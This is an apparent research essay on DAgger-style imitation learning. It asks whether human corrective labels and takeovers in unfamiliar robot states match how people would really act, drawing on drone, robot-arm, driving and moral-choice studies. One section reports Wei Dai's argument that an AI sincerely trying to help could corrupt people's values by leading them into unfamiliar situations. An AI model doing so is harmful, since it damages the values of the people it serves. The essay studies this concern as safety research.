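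In a longer follow-up, *Active Imitation Learning*, Judah, Fern and colleagues (2014) suggested a remedy in which the expert could declare a query "bad" and refuse to give an action. They meant this for states that the expert would rarely or never encounter and may therefore have no natural preference about. In their words, "the choice does not arise for the expert or is unimportant". A refusal would still mark the state as one to avoid, and in future work they planned to use that information both to choose later queries and to adjust the policy. Their 2011 system had used "bad" answers to choose better queries, but not to adjust the policy.

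Their experiments, which used programs as the expert, show when off-path labels are useful. In the bicycle simulation, a bicycle that fell stayed down for the rest of the run. Two comparison methods picked states from the whole range of possibilities, and both did badly because nearly all their questions concerned bicycles that had fallen or were about to. The team's own method, which favoured states that its current policies were likely to visit, matched the expert after just over 50 questions when it retrained after each one. When it retrained only after a batch of 100 questions, the first batch came from policies that crashed early, and performance got worse.

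In a simulation of driving on a busy five-lane highway, by contrast, labels from almost any state were useful, and a method that ignored where the expert went did about as well as the team's own. A driver in an odd position among other cars can usually still do something sensible, unlike the rider of a bicycle that is already on the ground.

This suggests a problem with the proposed definition, which groups states the expert never meets with states where nothing the expert does matters. The fallen bicycle is both. The car facing the wrong way is very rare for a competent driver, but the choice of action there matters a great deal, and most drivers would have a strong opinion about it. If experts answered "bad" wherever they wouldn't have gone themselves, they would refuse many of the labels that DAgger is meant to collect. It would probably be better to let them choose between "no action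 helps here" and "I don't know what I would do". The learner should avoid both kinds of state, but only the second answer shows that the human data have run out.

A refusal also leaves the policy without an action, and a car on a motorway has to do something. The designers would need a default, such as braking to a stop. That default would be their own advice applied to a whole class of states at once, though it would at least be easy to see and argue about.

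In the worst case, honest refusals weaken DAgger's guarantee as much as the same number of wrong labels, because the policy may act wrongly in every state where the expert declines to answer. This assumes the expert could still take over in those states and recover. With T = 100 and u = 2, refusals in 5% of states can add 10 units of cost. Designers can at least see which states the expert refused to label.

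### Skill in unfamiliar positions

Any answer the expert does give is about an unfamiliar situation. Psychologists have found that unfamiliarity can change both how experts think and how well they perform.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, tested expert chess players of similar general strength who specialised in different openings, the set sequences of moves with which games begin. The players recalled positions and solved problems, some from their own openings and some from openings that other players specialised in. With their own openings, they performed at about the level of players one standard deviation above them in general skill. They also considered fewer lines of play, and followed each one further, in familiar positions than in unfamiliar ones.

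For corrective labels, the change of method is the more troubling result. Studying a player's moves in familiar positions to predict their moves in strange ones would mean studying a different way of choosing moves. The same could be true of a drone pilot who ordinarily makes early, gentle turns. However, a drop of one standard deviation is moderate. The players were still experts outside their openings, whereas a cloned policy can fail completely outside its training data.

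The chess problems were also a mild test, because every position that was unfamiliar to one player was well known to another, whereas nobody knows an unreached state well. The study also has no bearing on whether a label matches placement behaviour, because a position is equally unfamiliar whether a player has to play it or only recommend a move.

Airline pilots face a dangerous version of this problem. Regulations require their regular checks to use standardised scenarios, so pilots more or less know what is coming, and training for the checks is often just as predictable. Landman (2018) cites research suggesting that skills acquired this way are brittle. The study compared predictable simulator training with more unpredictable and varied training. The groups didn't differ significantly on the control tests, but the unpredictable training transferred better to unexpected situations. So two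 pilots can perform equally well in ordinary tests and still behave differently when something unforeseen happens, and a designer who selects an expert by watching them do the task normally would miss this difference.

In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a literature review for the US aviation regulator, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that "if this, then that" checklists are no longer enough as aircraft become more complex, because nobody can list every state an aircraft might get into. They also expect the remaining surprises to become rarer and stranger as automation improves. Similarly, once a few rounds of DAgger have dealt with the common mistakes, the states that still need labels may be the ones the expert has least experience with.

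Much of a pilot's difficulty comes from surprise, though, whereas a person labelling recordings expects odd situations and, if the task allows it, can pause and think. Their labels may therefore be better than what they would do if they suddenly found themselves in the state. Better labels help the policy's performance, but they depart from placement behaviour.

Labelling is also practice. A pilot who has labelled several hundred images of approaching tree trunks has had the kind of varied exposure to trouble that helped Landman's pilots. By the last round, the pilot may react differently than in the first. DAgger pools the labels from all rounds as though one fixed policy π* had produced them.

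### What people say and what they do

Whether people's advice matches what they do when placed in the state is a separate question, and the best evidence on it comes from experiments on moral choices. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave volunteers £20. In each of 20 rounds, a volunteer could pay up to £1 to reduce an electric shock to another person, and paying the full £1 cancelled the shock. At the end, volunteers could multiply their remaining money by a random factor of up to ten, so they could gain as much as £200.

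Twenty people did this believing it was real. They met the other person, felt a mild sample shock themselves, and watched a video of the other person's hand reacting to each shock. (The other person was working with the researchers, and the videos were prerecorded.) Another 26 people read a description of the same situation and said what they would do. On average, they said they would keep £1.53 of the £20, while the first group kept £12.52. Everyone in the first group kept some of the money, but only 7% of the second group said they would keep any.

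The researchers had also asked 88 people to predict the result, and 74% got it backwards, expecting people to do less harm when the shocks were real. So asking an expert what *other* people would do wouldn't help much.

Some of the gap may have come from the study's design. The imagining group read a short text and answered a general question about the money. The researchers recruited the other group for a study of economic decisions and had them move a slider 20 times. In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues gave people who were imagining the situation more and more of its context, and their answers moved step by step towards what people did in reality.

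*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, 2018) describes a similar comparison based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the laboratory, 192 students each saw two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students read a description of the scene and said whether they would press the button. They were twice as likely to say they would not press it as the students in the laboratory were to leave it unpressed.

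All the students had filled in a questionnaire with ten imaginary dilemmas. According to Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, the answers correlated with what students who only read about the mice said they would do, but didn't predict which of the students standing in front of the cages would press the button. Checking labels for consistency can therefore mislead, because people's hypothetical answers can agree with one another and still poorly predict what they do.

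In one of several replies to the mouse experiment, *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford pointed out that it wasn't the first of its kind and that it had replaced human victims with mice. In their earlier work, participants could click a switch to take a meal from one child in a Ugandan orphanage and give meals to five others, and were told that the real donation depended on their decision. More people acted in this scenario than said they would act in a standard trolley scenario. The difference is in the same direction as in the mouse experiment, but *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* cautions that the victims differed as well, so realism may not be the reason.

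Bialek (2019) rejected the conclusion that imaginary dilemmas reveal next to nothing about real decisions. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the leading theory of moral judgement, objects to treating every choice to act as a sign that someone weighed the consequences. A student might press the button because it feels wrong to do nothing for 20 seconds. The motive matters a good deal for theories of morality but less for labelling, because a learner copies the action whatever the motive, and the two groups of students did differ in their actions.

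A drone pilot has nothing to gain by labelling a turn "right" when they would have gone left, so the temptation that drove the shock experiment is missing from most labelling of physical tasks. The pilot also has far more context than a written scenario offers, because they see the real camera image and move a real joystick. If the second study by FeldmanHall and colleagues is any guide, these labels should be closer to real behaviour than questionnaire answers are. I expect a wider gap between labels and real behaviour when a person labels the choices of a program that trades shares or negotiates contracts. The person wouldn't keep the profit or lose their job over a missed target, so they could be more scrupulous in their labels than they would be if they were doing the job themselves.

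The gap does not always have the same direction, which makes it harder for designers to correct for. With the electric shocks, people in the real situation did more harm for their own benefit than people said they would, whereas with the mice, those in the real situation more often stepped in to reduce the total harm.

Familiarity itself can also change the direction of a moral judgement. Earlier work had found that people judge an action in a trolley problem differently depending on the role of the person who takes it. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) moved a problem with the same structure to a more familiar setting, and the effect of the role reversed. The cases were imaginary in both settings, so real stakes can't have caused the change.

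### Can human judgement itself fail out there?

Even a label that matched placement behaviour exactly would show only what a person does in a situation where human judgement has no track record. Wei Dai's *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* argues that this should worry people who work on AI safety. Machine-learning systems have trouble with distribution shift and with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool them. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems. An AI that was sincerely trying to help could then unintentionally corrupt people's values, just by bringing them into situations that their values don't handle well.

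In a related post, quoted on the wiki page *Human safety problem*, Dai suggests thinking of a human as a badly designed AI that has only "passed certain tests for a very narrow distribution of inputs". If that is right, when a cloned policy drifts into a state no human would reach and queries a human for help, both the policy and the human are outside their training distributions.

The comparison is suggestive, but people cope with novelty much better than cloned policies do. Hardly any drivers have practised facing the wrong way on a motorway, yet nearly every sober driver would understand at once that they had to get out of the traffic. The chess players lost some strength outside their openings but still played well. However, both examples show skill in pursuing an unchanged goal, whether surviving or winning, while Dai's claim is about values. The reversal that Gold and colleagues found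 is closer to Dai's claim, though it falls far short of showing that people's values break down in strange conditions. Dai has also called for empirical work on how serious the problem is.

People also disagree about which part of human judgement provides the protection. Dai counts moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms. One objection is that reflection leads people astray and gut feeling holds them back. Someone may reason that a better society requires killing a whole class of people, and then find that they can't stomach it. The two views imply different ways of collecting labels. Experts should have plenty of time to consider a strange state if reflection is the safeguard, but a quick reaction is worth more if the safeguard is instinct. In that case, a labeller who sits in a quiet room with a pause button may talk themselves into something they would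 never do in person.

The disagreement hardly matters for the drone. The pilot can still recognise a tree trunk, however unlikely the drone's route to it, and if the pilot's label is bad, the drone will hit the tree and the mistake will be obvious. Dai's worry applies more to a program that drafts policies or business plans and has arrived at a scheme no person would have thought of. The expert who labels its next step may have no reliable instinct about the scheme and no experience of anything like it, and it could take years to find out whether the label was a mistake.

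## Do people label a robot's states the way they would act in them?

For a drone or a robot arm, researchers can check fairly directly whether a person's labels match what that person would do, by giving them the controls and comparing their actions with their labels. Hardly anyone has done exactly this, but three studies of human labellers come close, and some newer work is also relevant.

A label can differ from placement behaviour for two reasons. *Interface error* comes from how researchers collect the label, for example with a joystick that moves nothing or a video that runs too fast. It would occur even in a state the person reaches every day. *State error* is the additional error caused by the person's unfamiliarity with the state. A pilot who has never been half a metre from a tree trunk may misjudge how they would react there, however good the equipment is. Engineers can improve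 the equipment, but they can't do much about the unfamiliarity, because DAgger most needs labels in unfamiliar states.

### A joystick with no effect

Ross and colleagues ran into interface error as soon as their drone flew under its own policy and the pilot's joystick no longer moved it. The pilot could still easily choose between left and right, but found it much harder to judge how sharply to turn. A pilot normally pushes the stick, watches the picture start to swing and eases off. Here the picture didn't respond to the stick, and the pilot often turned too hard. The researchers warn that performance can get worse quickly if the learner starts to copy such turns.

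To remedy this, they drew a vertical line over the camera picture that slid left or right with the joystick, showing roughly where the drone would go under the pilot's command. A second line showed the policy's command. They report that the pilot's labels improved.

The pilot's labels could also lag behind the images. A pilot who is labelling, unlike one who is flying, doesn't know what the drone is about to do. If the policy suddenly turns the drone towards a nearby tree, the pilot has to notice and push the other way, and meanwhile the software pairs each new image with the joystick's current position. If the pilot takes 0.3 seconds to react, then at ten commands a second, three images of a drone turning towards a tree go into the training set with the label "straight on". Hurrying to keep up also makes the labels less accurate.

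The researchers therefore let the pilot label a recording played at a third of its original speed. The same 0.3 seconds then covers only 0.1 seconds of flight, so one image gets the wrong label instead of three. For faster flights, they suggest slowing the replay further.

Slow replay makes the labels better but not necessarily closer to how a pilot would act, because a pilot who suddenly got the controls would also react late. The designer of a human base distribution would have to decide whether it should represent how people act at normal speed or how they would act with three times as long to think.

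A slow replay also can't show everything that matters about the drone's motion. In one flight through dense forest, the final policy passed a tree on the left, although going right looked more natural from the images. The drone was still drifting left from its previous swerve, which made turning right harder. The policy had a sensor reading of that drift, but a person labelling the same moment would have to infer it from the video.

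For safety, the pilot could take control or force an emergency landing when a crash was close. The researchers acknowledge that the dataset therefore covers only some of the states DAgger would visit, and that the guarantee holds only if some policy can stay within the safe ones. These interventions also left the dataset with few labels from the last moments before a crash, when state error would probably be largest.

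The researchers observed all of this while building a working drone. They didn't measure how far the pilot oversteered or test the sliding line separately from the slow replay. In the dense forest, the second policy, which was the first trained on corrective labels, flew slightly worse than the initial policy, and the third flew much better. The dip could be due to poor labels or chance.

### Ten students and a robot arm

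Laskey and colleagues measured the problem with a robot arm that could rotate at its base and extend. The arm had to push one object out of a cluster of four, until the object's centre was at least 10 centimetres from the centres of the others. A neural network chose each small movement based on an overhead camera image.

Ten students who knew robotics, but not the algorithms under comparison, taught the robot. After some practice, each student gave 20 demonstrations by driving the arm with an Xbox controller. Each then gave 40 more demonstrations and, as a separate method, labeled 40 of the robot's own attempts in two DAgger rounds of 20. The order of the two methods varied between students. To label an attempt, the student watched a video of it at half speed and used a mouse to show how the arm should have moved, while an overlay displayed the size of the indicated movement. The students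 therefore had both of the drone pilot's aids in some form.

The researchers tested each policy 30 times. Policies trained on 60 demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 labelled attempts succeeded about 40%.

Bad labels from the students are only one possible reason for the gap of 20 percentage points. The half-trained robot wandered into parts of the table where the students never took it, and getting back sometimes meant reversing or changing direction sharply. The DAgger policies were also worse at predicting labels held back from training, with an average error of 3.4 millimetres in extension and 0.014 radians in rotation, against 2.1 millimetres and 0.009 radians for the policies trained on demonstrations. That could be because the right corrections were complicated or because the students gave them erratically. Laskey and colleagues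 had also proved that DAgger can fail even with perfect labels.

The researchers therefore ran a follow-up with five of the participants. Each drove the arm through five demonstrations and then tried to reproduce those movements in the labelling interface. The correlation between the labels and the real commands was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extension, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly in step. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that a straight-line relationship between the two accounts for, which is 36% for rotation and 5% for extension.

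The follow-up isolates interface error and has no bearing on state error, because participants labelled only their own runs, in states they had just reached. People sometimes cite this study as evidence that humans can't label a robot's mistakes, but the follow-up didn't include any. The result is still striking because conditions were about as favourable as they could be. Participants had already chosen an action in every state they labelled and may have remembered some of those states.

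A person who always asked for exactly twice the real movement would have a correlation of 1, so the low correlations indicate inconsistency rather than steady exaggeration like the drone pilot's. But a constant delay would also lower the correlation, even if every movement were otherwise right. And if the participants extended the arm at nearly the same rate throughout, small labelling errors would be enough to produce a figure like 0.22. It would also help to know how closely people match themselves when they drive the arm twice from the same position, since their choices may be partly random. With five people and 25 runs, the study is good evidence that this interface distorted what people meant, but it can't show how large the distortion is in general.

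### Why inconsistent labels do more harm than noise

In the simulations by Laskey and colleagues, random errors in the labels averaged out. To see why human errors may not, write each label as

label = a(s) + b(s) + n.

Here a(s) is what the person would really do in state s, b(s) is their average error in that state, and n is the remaining error, which varies between labels and averages zero. A learner that minimises squared error, like the drone's, is trained towards the average label, a(s) + b(s).

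Averaging N independent labels from similar states divides the typical effect of n by the square root of N, but it doesn't reduce the average error b(s). If a driver's steering-wheel labels vary randomly by 30 degrees, that variation shifts the average of 100 labels by only about 3 degrees.

Delay is an error of this kind. A late label is the same as a punctual one on a long straight stretch, but it differs when the robot has just done something unexpected, which is when the learner needs a correction.

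Inconsistent labels can cause problems even when each one is sensible. Suppose the drone is heading for a tree trunk, and the pilot labels half of such images "hard left" and the other half "hard right". Either turn would avoid the tree, but their average would send the drone straight into it. A learner that can represent two separate options could cope with this, but the drone's policy was a weighted sum of image features and had to output a single number.

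Even noise that would average out over many labels is a problem when labels are scarce, as they often are in unreached states. If the learner has three labels near a state, averaging them reduces the 30-degree wobble only to about 17 degrees.

Errors also matter more early in a task. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on how far the learner's mix of states can drift from the expert's:

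drift ≤ (1/T) × Σₜ (T − t) Dₜ, for t = 0 to T − 1.

Dₜ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities in the states that the learner reaches at step t. Labels that the learner can't fit make Dₜ larger. The drift is also a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The factor T − t is the number of steps left, so in a 100-step task, a mismatch throughout the first ten steps adds about 17 times as much to the bound as the same mismatch throughout the last ten.

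Belkhale and colleagues found that, in several sets of human demonstrations, policies trained on less consistent actions often performed worse. That fits the argument, although people who act inconsistently may also be less skilled in other ways.

### Learning each person's habits

If a person's labelling errors are predictable, a program might be able to undo them. Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022) tried this in *MIND MELD*, using a driving simulator in which people used a steering wheel to teach a simulated car to reach a ball without hitting obstacles.

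The researchers started with 16 prerecorded drives, some good and some bad. For each moment in these drives, a route planner found a good path to the ball and a controller calculated the wheel angle needed to follow it. Then 76 people labeled the same drives, four of which were only for practice. Using the labels from the other 12 drives, the researchers trained a neural network to predict the difference between the calculated angle and the person's.

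The network takes as input the person's labels from shortly before to shortly after a given moment, and a short list of numbers that represents the person's labelling style. The later labels help because someone who reacts half a second late gives the right label for that moment half a second after it. Training adjusts the list together with the network. An extra term in the training objective favours lists that a second network can recover from the person's labels and the predicted corrections, because otherwise the list might have little to do with the person.

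Another 42 people then tested the system. Each labelled the calibration drives, and the program adjusted only that person's list of numbers, leaving the network unchanged. After that, the program added a predicted correction to every label the person gave.

Across all 118 participants, the lists correlated with people's tendency to turn the wheel too far or not far enough (0.47 in absolute value) and with their tendency to respond late or early (0.49). For the 42 new people, the labels improved by 37.6%. Each of them trained one car by cloning, one with DAgger and one with MIND MELD. The MIND MELD car reached the ball 2.1 times as often as the DAgger car and 2.6 times as often as the cloned one. Its advantage over DAgger was larger for people who tended to label late (a correlation of 0.36), which is some of the best evidence that late labels hurt DAgger.

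The method had looked even better with artificial labellers. In *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021) simulated people who over- or under-corrected and responded early or late by known amounts. Labels improved by 55% even on tasks the network hadn't trained on. Real people probably have habits that the size and timing of corrections don't fully capture.

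"Improvement" here means that the labels moved closer to the planner's answer, which needn't be what the person would have done at the wheel. Let a be the label, h the angle the person would really choose if they were driving, and o the planner's angle. The correction that the network learns is

o − a = (h − a) + (o − h).

Suppose a driver would turn the wheel 30 degrees to get round an obstacle, but gives a label of 50 degrees because the wheel has no effect during labelling. The planner, which passes closer to the obstacle, would turn it 20 degrees. The full correction is therefore −30 degrees, of which −20 removes the labelling error and −10 removes the driver's preference for leaving more room. MIND MELD removes both without distinguishing between them, so the figure of 37.6% doesn't show whether the labels moved closer to what people would actually do. This hardly matters when the task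 is to reach an orange ball, but the driver's preference is part of what the designer of a human base distribution wants to keep.

Researchers could probably adapt the method by calibrating it on recordings of each person's own driving, as in the robot-arm follow-up, so that the corrections aim at h instead of o. But the recordings would cover only states the person reaches, and using the method elsewhere would assume that people label strange states with the same habits. Schrum and colleagues already assume that a person's style is consistent across tasks, and they expect it to change over longer periods.

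In this study, unlike the robot arm one, uncorrected DAgger did no worse than cloning. Its car finished closer to the ball on average (24.8 against 28.2 in the simulator's units), a statistically significant difference. One possible reason is that the drivers labelled with a steering wheel, the natural way to control a car, whereas the students training the arm had to switch from a game controller to a mouse. The students had also given 20 demonstrations before any labelling began, while the drivers gave one, so the cloned car had much less data to learn from.

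### What the studies of 2025 and 2026 add

Some robotics researchers have since stopped asking people for labels of this kind. *RoboCopilot* (2025) describes relabelling a robot's run afterwards as quite difficult for a human, especially when the robot is handling objects, and has the person take control instead. Most recent studies with human participants therefore examine corrections that move the robot. They can't establish how good labels given without control are, but they do show which problems remain when the person's input controls the robot.

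The recorded action may not be what the person meant. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) notes that when control passes abruptly from a policy to a person, the data include the resulting delay and jolt. A person using a joystick or similar device also needs a short time to adjust before their corrections are accurate. To reduce these errors, Xu, Hou and colleagues built a handle on the robot's arm that let people push it gently off course while the policy kept running. The need for this handle suggests that interface errors can occur even when the person's input moves the robot.

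Corrections also depend on what people think of the robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a shape in the hole of the matching colour. They could push the arm whenever they thought it needed correcting. Without corrections, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of its attempts for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half. People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent robot and were more likely to give the competent one corrections it didn't need. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust the competent robot too much and miss its mistakes.

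The participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following a fixed plan. Some of those with the bad robot may have given up on teaching it because it never improved. Even so, the result casts doubt on the idea of an expert policy π*(s) that depends only on the state. DAgger's robot improves from round to round, so a labeller's standards could change during training.

Slow reflexes aren't the only reason experts step in late. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), the expert supervised simulated vehicles and often intervened late without being told to. Sometimes the expert didn't react in time, and at other times they saw a mistake building up and waited to see whether the program would recover. Policies trained on late interventions did worse overall because they had examples of getting out of trouble but few of avoiding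 it. Slowing down a video wouldn't stop an expert from choosing to wait. If a drone pilot leaves the joystick centred while waiting, the software records that as a recommendation to fly straight on.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. Eight people with experience controlling robots supervised a simulated arm remotely as it learned three tasks, and took control when it seemed to be failing or making no progress. The researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used it to estimate how many steps remained to the goal after an action. On average, human actions during interventions left 3.16 times as many steps as the best action would have, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary human demonstrations.

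In 30.1% of the interventions, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took over. By the same estimates, the human's action was better than the one the robot was about to take in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Teegavarapu and colleagues note that people sometimes steered towards a different but workable solution, such as gripping an object from the other side, so judging them by the reference policy may be a little unfair.

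A joystick with no effect can't explain why people did worse in interventions than in demonstrations, because the robot moved as they directed in both cases. One plausible explanation is that the states were strange to them. Another is that they had to take control in the middle of a movement, which a demonstration doesn't require. Even if strangeness is the cause, the result would show only that people *act* worse in states the robot has reached. That isn't state error as defined above, because a label could still match those worse actions. The 3.16 is a concern for a designer who wants good performance, but one who wants human behaviour may have to accept it, since that is how people act in those states.

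Other recent work does not test how accurate corrections are. In the *BlenDAgger* (2026) user study, 14 non-experts corrected a robot using two methods, then answered questions that included whether they had known when it needed correcting and how smooth the process felt. In one part of the study, they supervised an improved policy that had learned from expert data rather than from their own corrections. *ROVE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, assumes that human interventions are a mixture of good and bad.

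### The missing experiment

To separate interface error from state error, researchers would have to vary two things independently: who reached the state, and whether the person's response controls the robot. The existing studies cover the combinations like this:

| | The person labels | The person acts |
|---|---|---|
| **The person reached the state** | Follow-up by Laskey and colleagues | Ordinary demonstrations |
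| **The robot reached the state** | Ross and colleagues; main study by Laskey and colleagues; Schrum and colleagues | Teegavarapu and colleagues |

The robot-arm follow-up compares the two cells in the top row, so it measures interface error. The main robot-arm study compares demonstrations with labels of the robot's attempts, so the states and the way people give actions both change. No published study seems to have collected data from the same people for all four cells, or even for the two in the bottom row.

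Researchers could use a racing game like the one in the original DAgger experiments, modified so that they could restore any position exactly. Twenty people and a half-trained policy would each drive some laps. The researchers would then pick 50 moments from each person's own laps and 50 from the policy's. The policy's moments would all come from places near the edge of the track that no human lap had come close to.

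Each person would respond to every recorded moment in two ways, both times after watching the two seconds leading up to it. In one, they would turn a steering wheel that has no effect while the recording continues. In the other, the same wheel would control the kart. Only the first fraction of a second of steering would be comparable, because after that the kart they are driving would no longer be where it was in the recording. The trials would have to be shuffled and spread over several days so that people couldn't repeat what they remembered.

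They would also have to drive from each moment twice, to show how consistent people are with themselves. In an invented example, two attempts from the same position differ by 5 degrees on average in a person's own states and by 9 degrees in the policy's states, while labels differ from actions by 12 and 20 degrees. In people's own states, labelling then adds about 7 degrees to their ordinary variation, which is interface error. In the policy's states it adds about 11 degrees, of which roughly 4 are state error. Without the repeated attempts, state error would have appeared to be 8 degrees, because people are also less consistent near the edge when they are actually driving.

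The evidence from chess players and airline pilots gives some reason to expect that people would act differently in the strange states, but much less reason to expect that their labels would be further from their actions. Most of the difference between labels and actions could easily come from the steering wheel. If so, a version of MIND MELD calibrated on people's own driving should work near the edge of the track as well as in the middle. The experiment would be much harder with a real drone, because someone would have to repeatedly start flights a metre from a tree, with the drone already moving towards it, and hand the pilot the controls.

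## Are labels more faithful when the human takes over the controls?

The drone pilot and the robot-arm students had to show what they would do without being able to do it. The obvious remedy is a *takeover*, in which the human takes the controls and acts instead of labelling while the learner acts. The recording then shows what the person really did in a situation the learner reached, which is about as close to placement behaviour as ordinary robot training comes. However, the person also decides when to take over, needs time to do it, and from then on changes where the robot goes, all of which affects the data.

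### How HG-DAgger works

The best-known takeover method comes from Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*. HG stands for "human-gated", meaning that a person decides who is in control. For a car, the procedure is:

1. The researchers train a first policy by cloning a human driver.
2. The policy drives while the human watches.
3. When the human thinks the car has got into an unsafe state, they take the controls.
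4. They steer back to safety, and the software records what the policy would have observed at each step, together with the human's action.
5. They hand control back to the policy, and the recording stops.
6. After a number of drives, the researchers add the new recordings to all the old data, train a new policy and return to step 2.

At every step, DAgger chooses at random whether the expert or the learned policy acts, and the mixing weight β is the probability that it chooses the expert. In HG-DAgger, the driver decides when to take control and how long to keep it.

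The change was made because people need to feel the effect of their actions to control a machine well, as the drone pilot's oversteering showed. Randomly giving the expert control some of the time doesn't solve the problem, because a car that responds to the wheel only some of the time seems to lag. Kelly and colleagues argue that people adapt to such a lag by steering differently, and the learner then copies the altered steering. Aviation has a similar problem, in which a pilot's overcorrections make the aircraft oscillate. Pilots who sense that an automatic system is sharing the controls tend to respond even more strongly.

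For delicate manual work, seeing the effect may not be enough. In their survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, Welte and Rayyes (2025) call touch feedback to the human teacher crucial for fine motor tasks. A person who takes over a robot hand with a joystick can see the fingers close around a cup but can't feel it.

### A real car and imaginary obstacles

Kelly and colleagues tested their method on a real car that had to weave between simulated stationary vehicles on a simulated two-lane road. A safety driver monitored the car, while the expert, who could see the simulated road, used a second steering wheel and set of pedals. The expert took control from the policy by turning the wheel and gave it back by pressing a button.

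All three methods started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 of the expert's actions. Each then had five more rounds of training with 2,000 new labels per round, except that HG-DAgger needed fewer in the last round because its policy rarely got into trouble. The final policies drove through the same five obstacle layouts:

| Method | Collisions | Road departures | Distance from human steering |
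|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1 | 6 | 0.1173 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 0.1057 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0.0834 |

The last column is the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how much the policy's distribution of steering angles differs from the human's and is 0 if the two are identical. HG-DAgger's distance was 21.1% smaller than DAgger's, which the researchers take as a sign of more human-like behaviour.

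That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the measure pools the steering angles from all the drives and ignores the states in which they occurred. Suppose a driver passes five cars on the left and five on the right, with equally sharp turns. A program that reversed each of the driver's turns would use every angle exactly as often as the driver, so its distance would be 0 even though it would hit all ten cars. To test whether a policy acts like the human, researchers would have to compare actions in matching states.

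The policies also reached different states. A car that keeps leaving the road has to steer back at angles a careful human driver rarely needs. Part of HG-DAgger's advantage may therefore come from staying in ordinary states, where acting like a human is easy. And because cloning and DAgger each drove only about a kilometre, one or two more or fewer incidents would considerably change the comparison between DAgger and HG-DAgger.

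The version of DAgger that lost used a coin toss to decide whether the expert or the learner had control at each step. The expert's share of control started at 85% and was multiplied by 0.85 each round, so the expert still had control at 44% of steps in the fifth round. In the simulated version of the task, DAgger's results became unstable in later rounds, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag had made the labels worse. The experiment is a good argument against the coin toss, but it doesn't show how takeovers compare with labels from a pilot who has a slowed-down replay and a line on the screen, as in the drone study.

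HG-DAgger also roughly identifies the states that the human data cover poorly. Its policy consists of several neural networks, whose outputs tend to diverge in such states. The software records the divergence at each human takeover and uses the average over the last quarter of the takeovers as a threshold. In simulation, the finished policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started from states above the threshold as when it started from states below it. For someone who cares where labels come from, a warning that the policy is above the threshold could be as valuable as another batch of labels.

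### Learning from the times when nobody steps in

HG-DAgger discards the data recorded while the learner is driving. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, point out that a policy trained only on recoveries can copy them perfectly without learning to avoid the situations that require them. They construct a case in which such a policy does very badly. The ordinary driving in HG-DAgger's first dataset should reduce the problem, but its share of the data shrinks as each round adds more recoveries.

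The EIL method uses the whole run and sorts its steps into three groups. Steps well before a takeover count as "good enough" because the human saw them and did not intervene. The last few steps before a takeover count as bad. The human's own steps are examples to copy.

The learner then trains a function Q(s, a) that gives each action in each state a score, with low scores being better. Training pushes the scores towards three conditions, where B is a fixed threshold:

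- Q(s, a) ≤ B for the good-enough steps
- Q(s, a) > B for the bad steps
- Q(s, human's action) < Q(s, any other action) during a takeover

When the policy drives, it takes the action with the lowest score. The researchers had to decide how many steps before a takeover to blame for it, and they chose 15, or about three metres of travel, because the car planned that far ahead.

When a human expert taught a one-tenth-scale car to turn right, HG-DAgger needed 223 steps of human control before the car consistently avoided collisions, and EIL needed 311. With cloning, the car still didn't avoid them consistently after 24 full demonstrations. But the HG-DAgger policy weaved from side to side, because sharp recoveries made up most of its data. Its jerkiness, by the researchers' measure, was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human.

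EIL looks less human when judged by how close the cars came to obstacles. The human kept an average distance of 0.675 metres, the HG-DAgger policy 0.437 and the EIL policy 0.396. One course with one small car doesn't prove much, but this is what we should expect if the human tolerated gaps they wouldn't have chosen. Spencer and colleagues say that the robot may act differently from the expert as long as the result is good enough. A "good enough" label therefore records that the person tolerated the robot's action.

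### The human chooses which states get labels

The same tolerance skews the actions that people record during takeovers. Imagine a drone drifting towards a tree. Half of the pilots watching are cautious and take over four metres from the trunk, while the rest wait until it is two metres away. At three metres, every recorded action comes from a cautious pilot who is already turning. If researchers instead handed the controls to randomly chosen pilots at three metres, half of them might fly straight on for another metre. The takeover data therefore show 100% of pilots turning at that distance, while the true figure for placement behaviour is 50%.

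Takeovers provide P(a | s, the person has taken over), while placement behaviour is P(a | placed in s). The two differ whenever the factors that make someone step in also affect how they steer. This can happen even with a single pilot, if they are more nervous on some days than on others.

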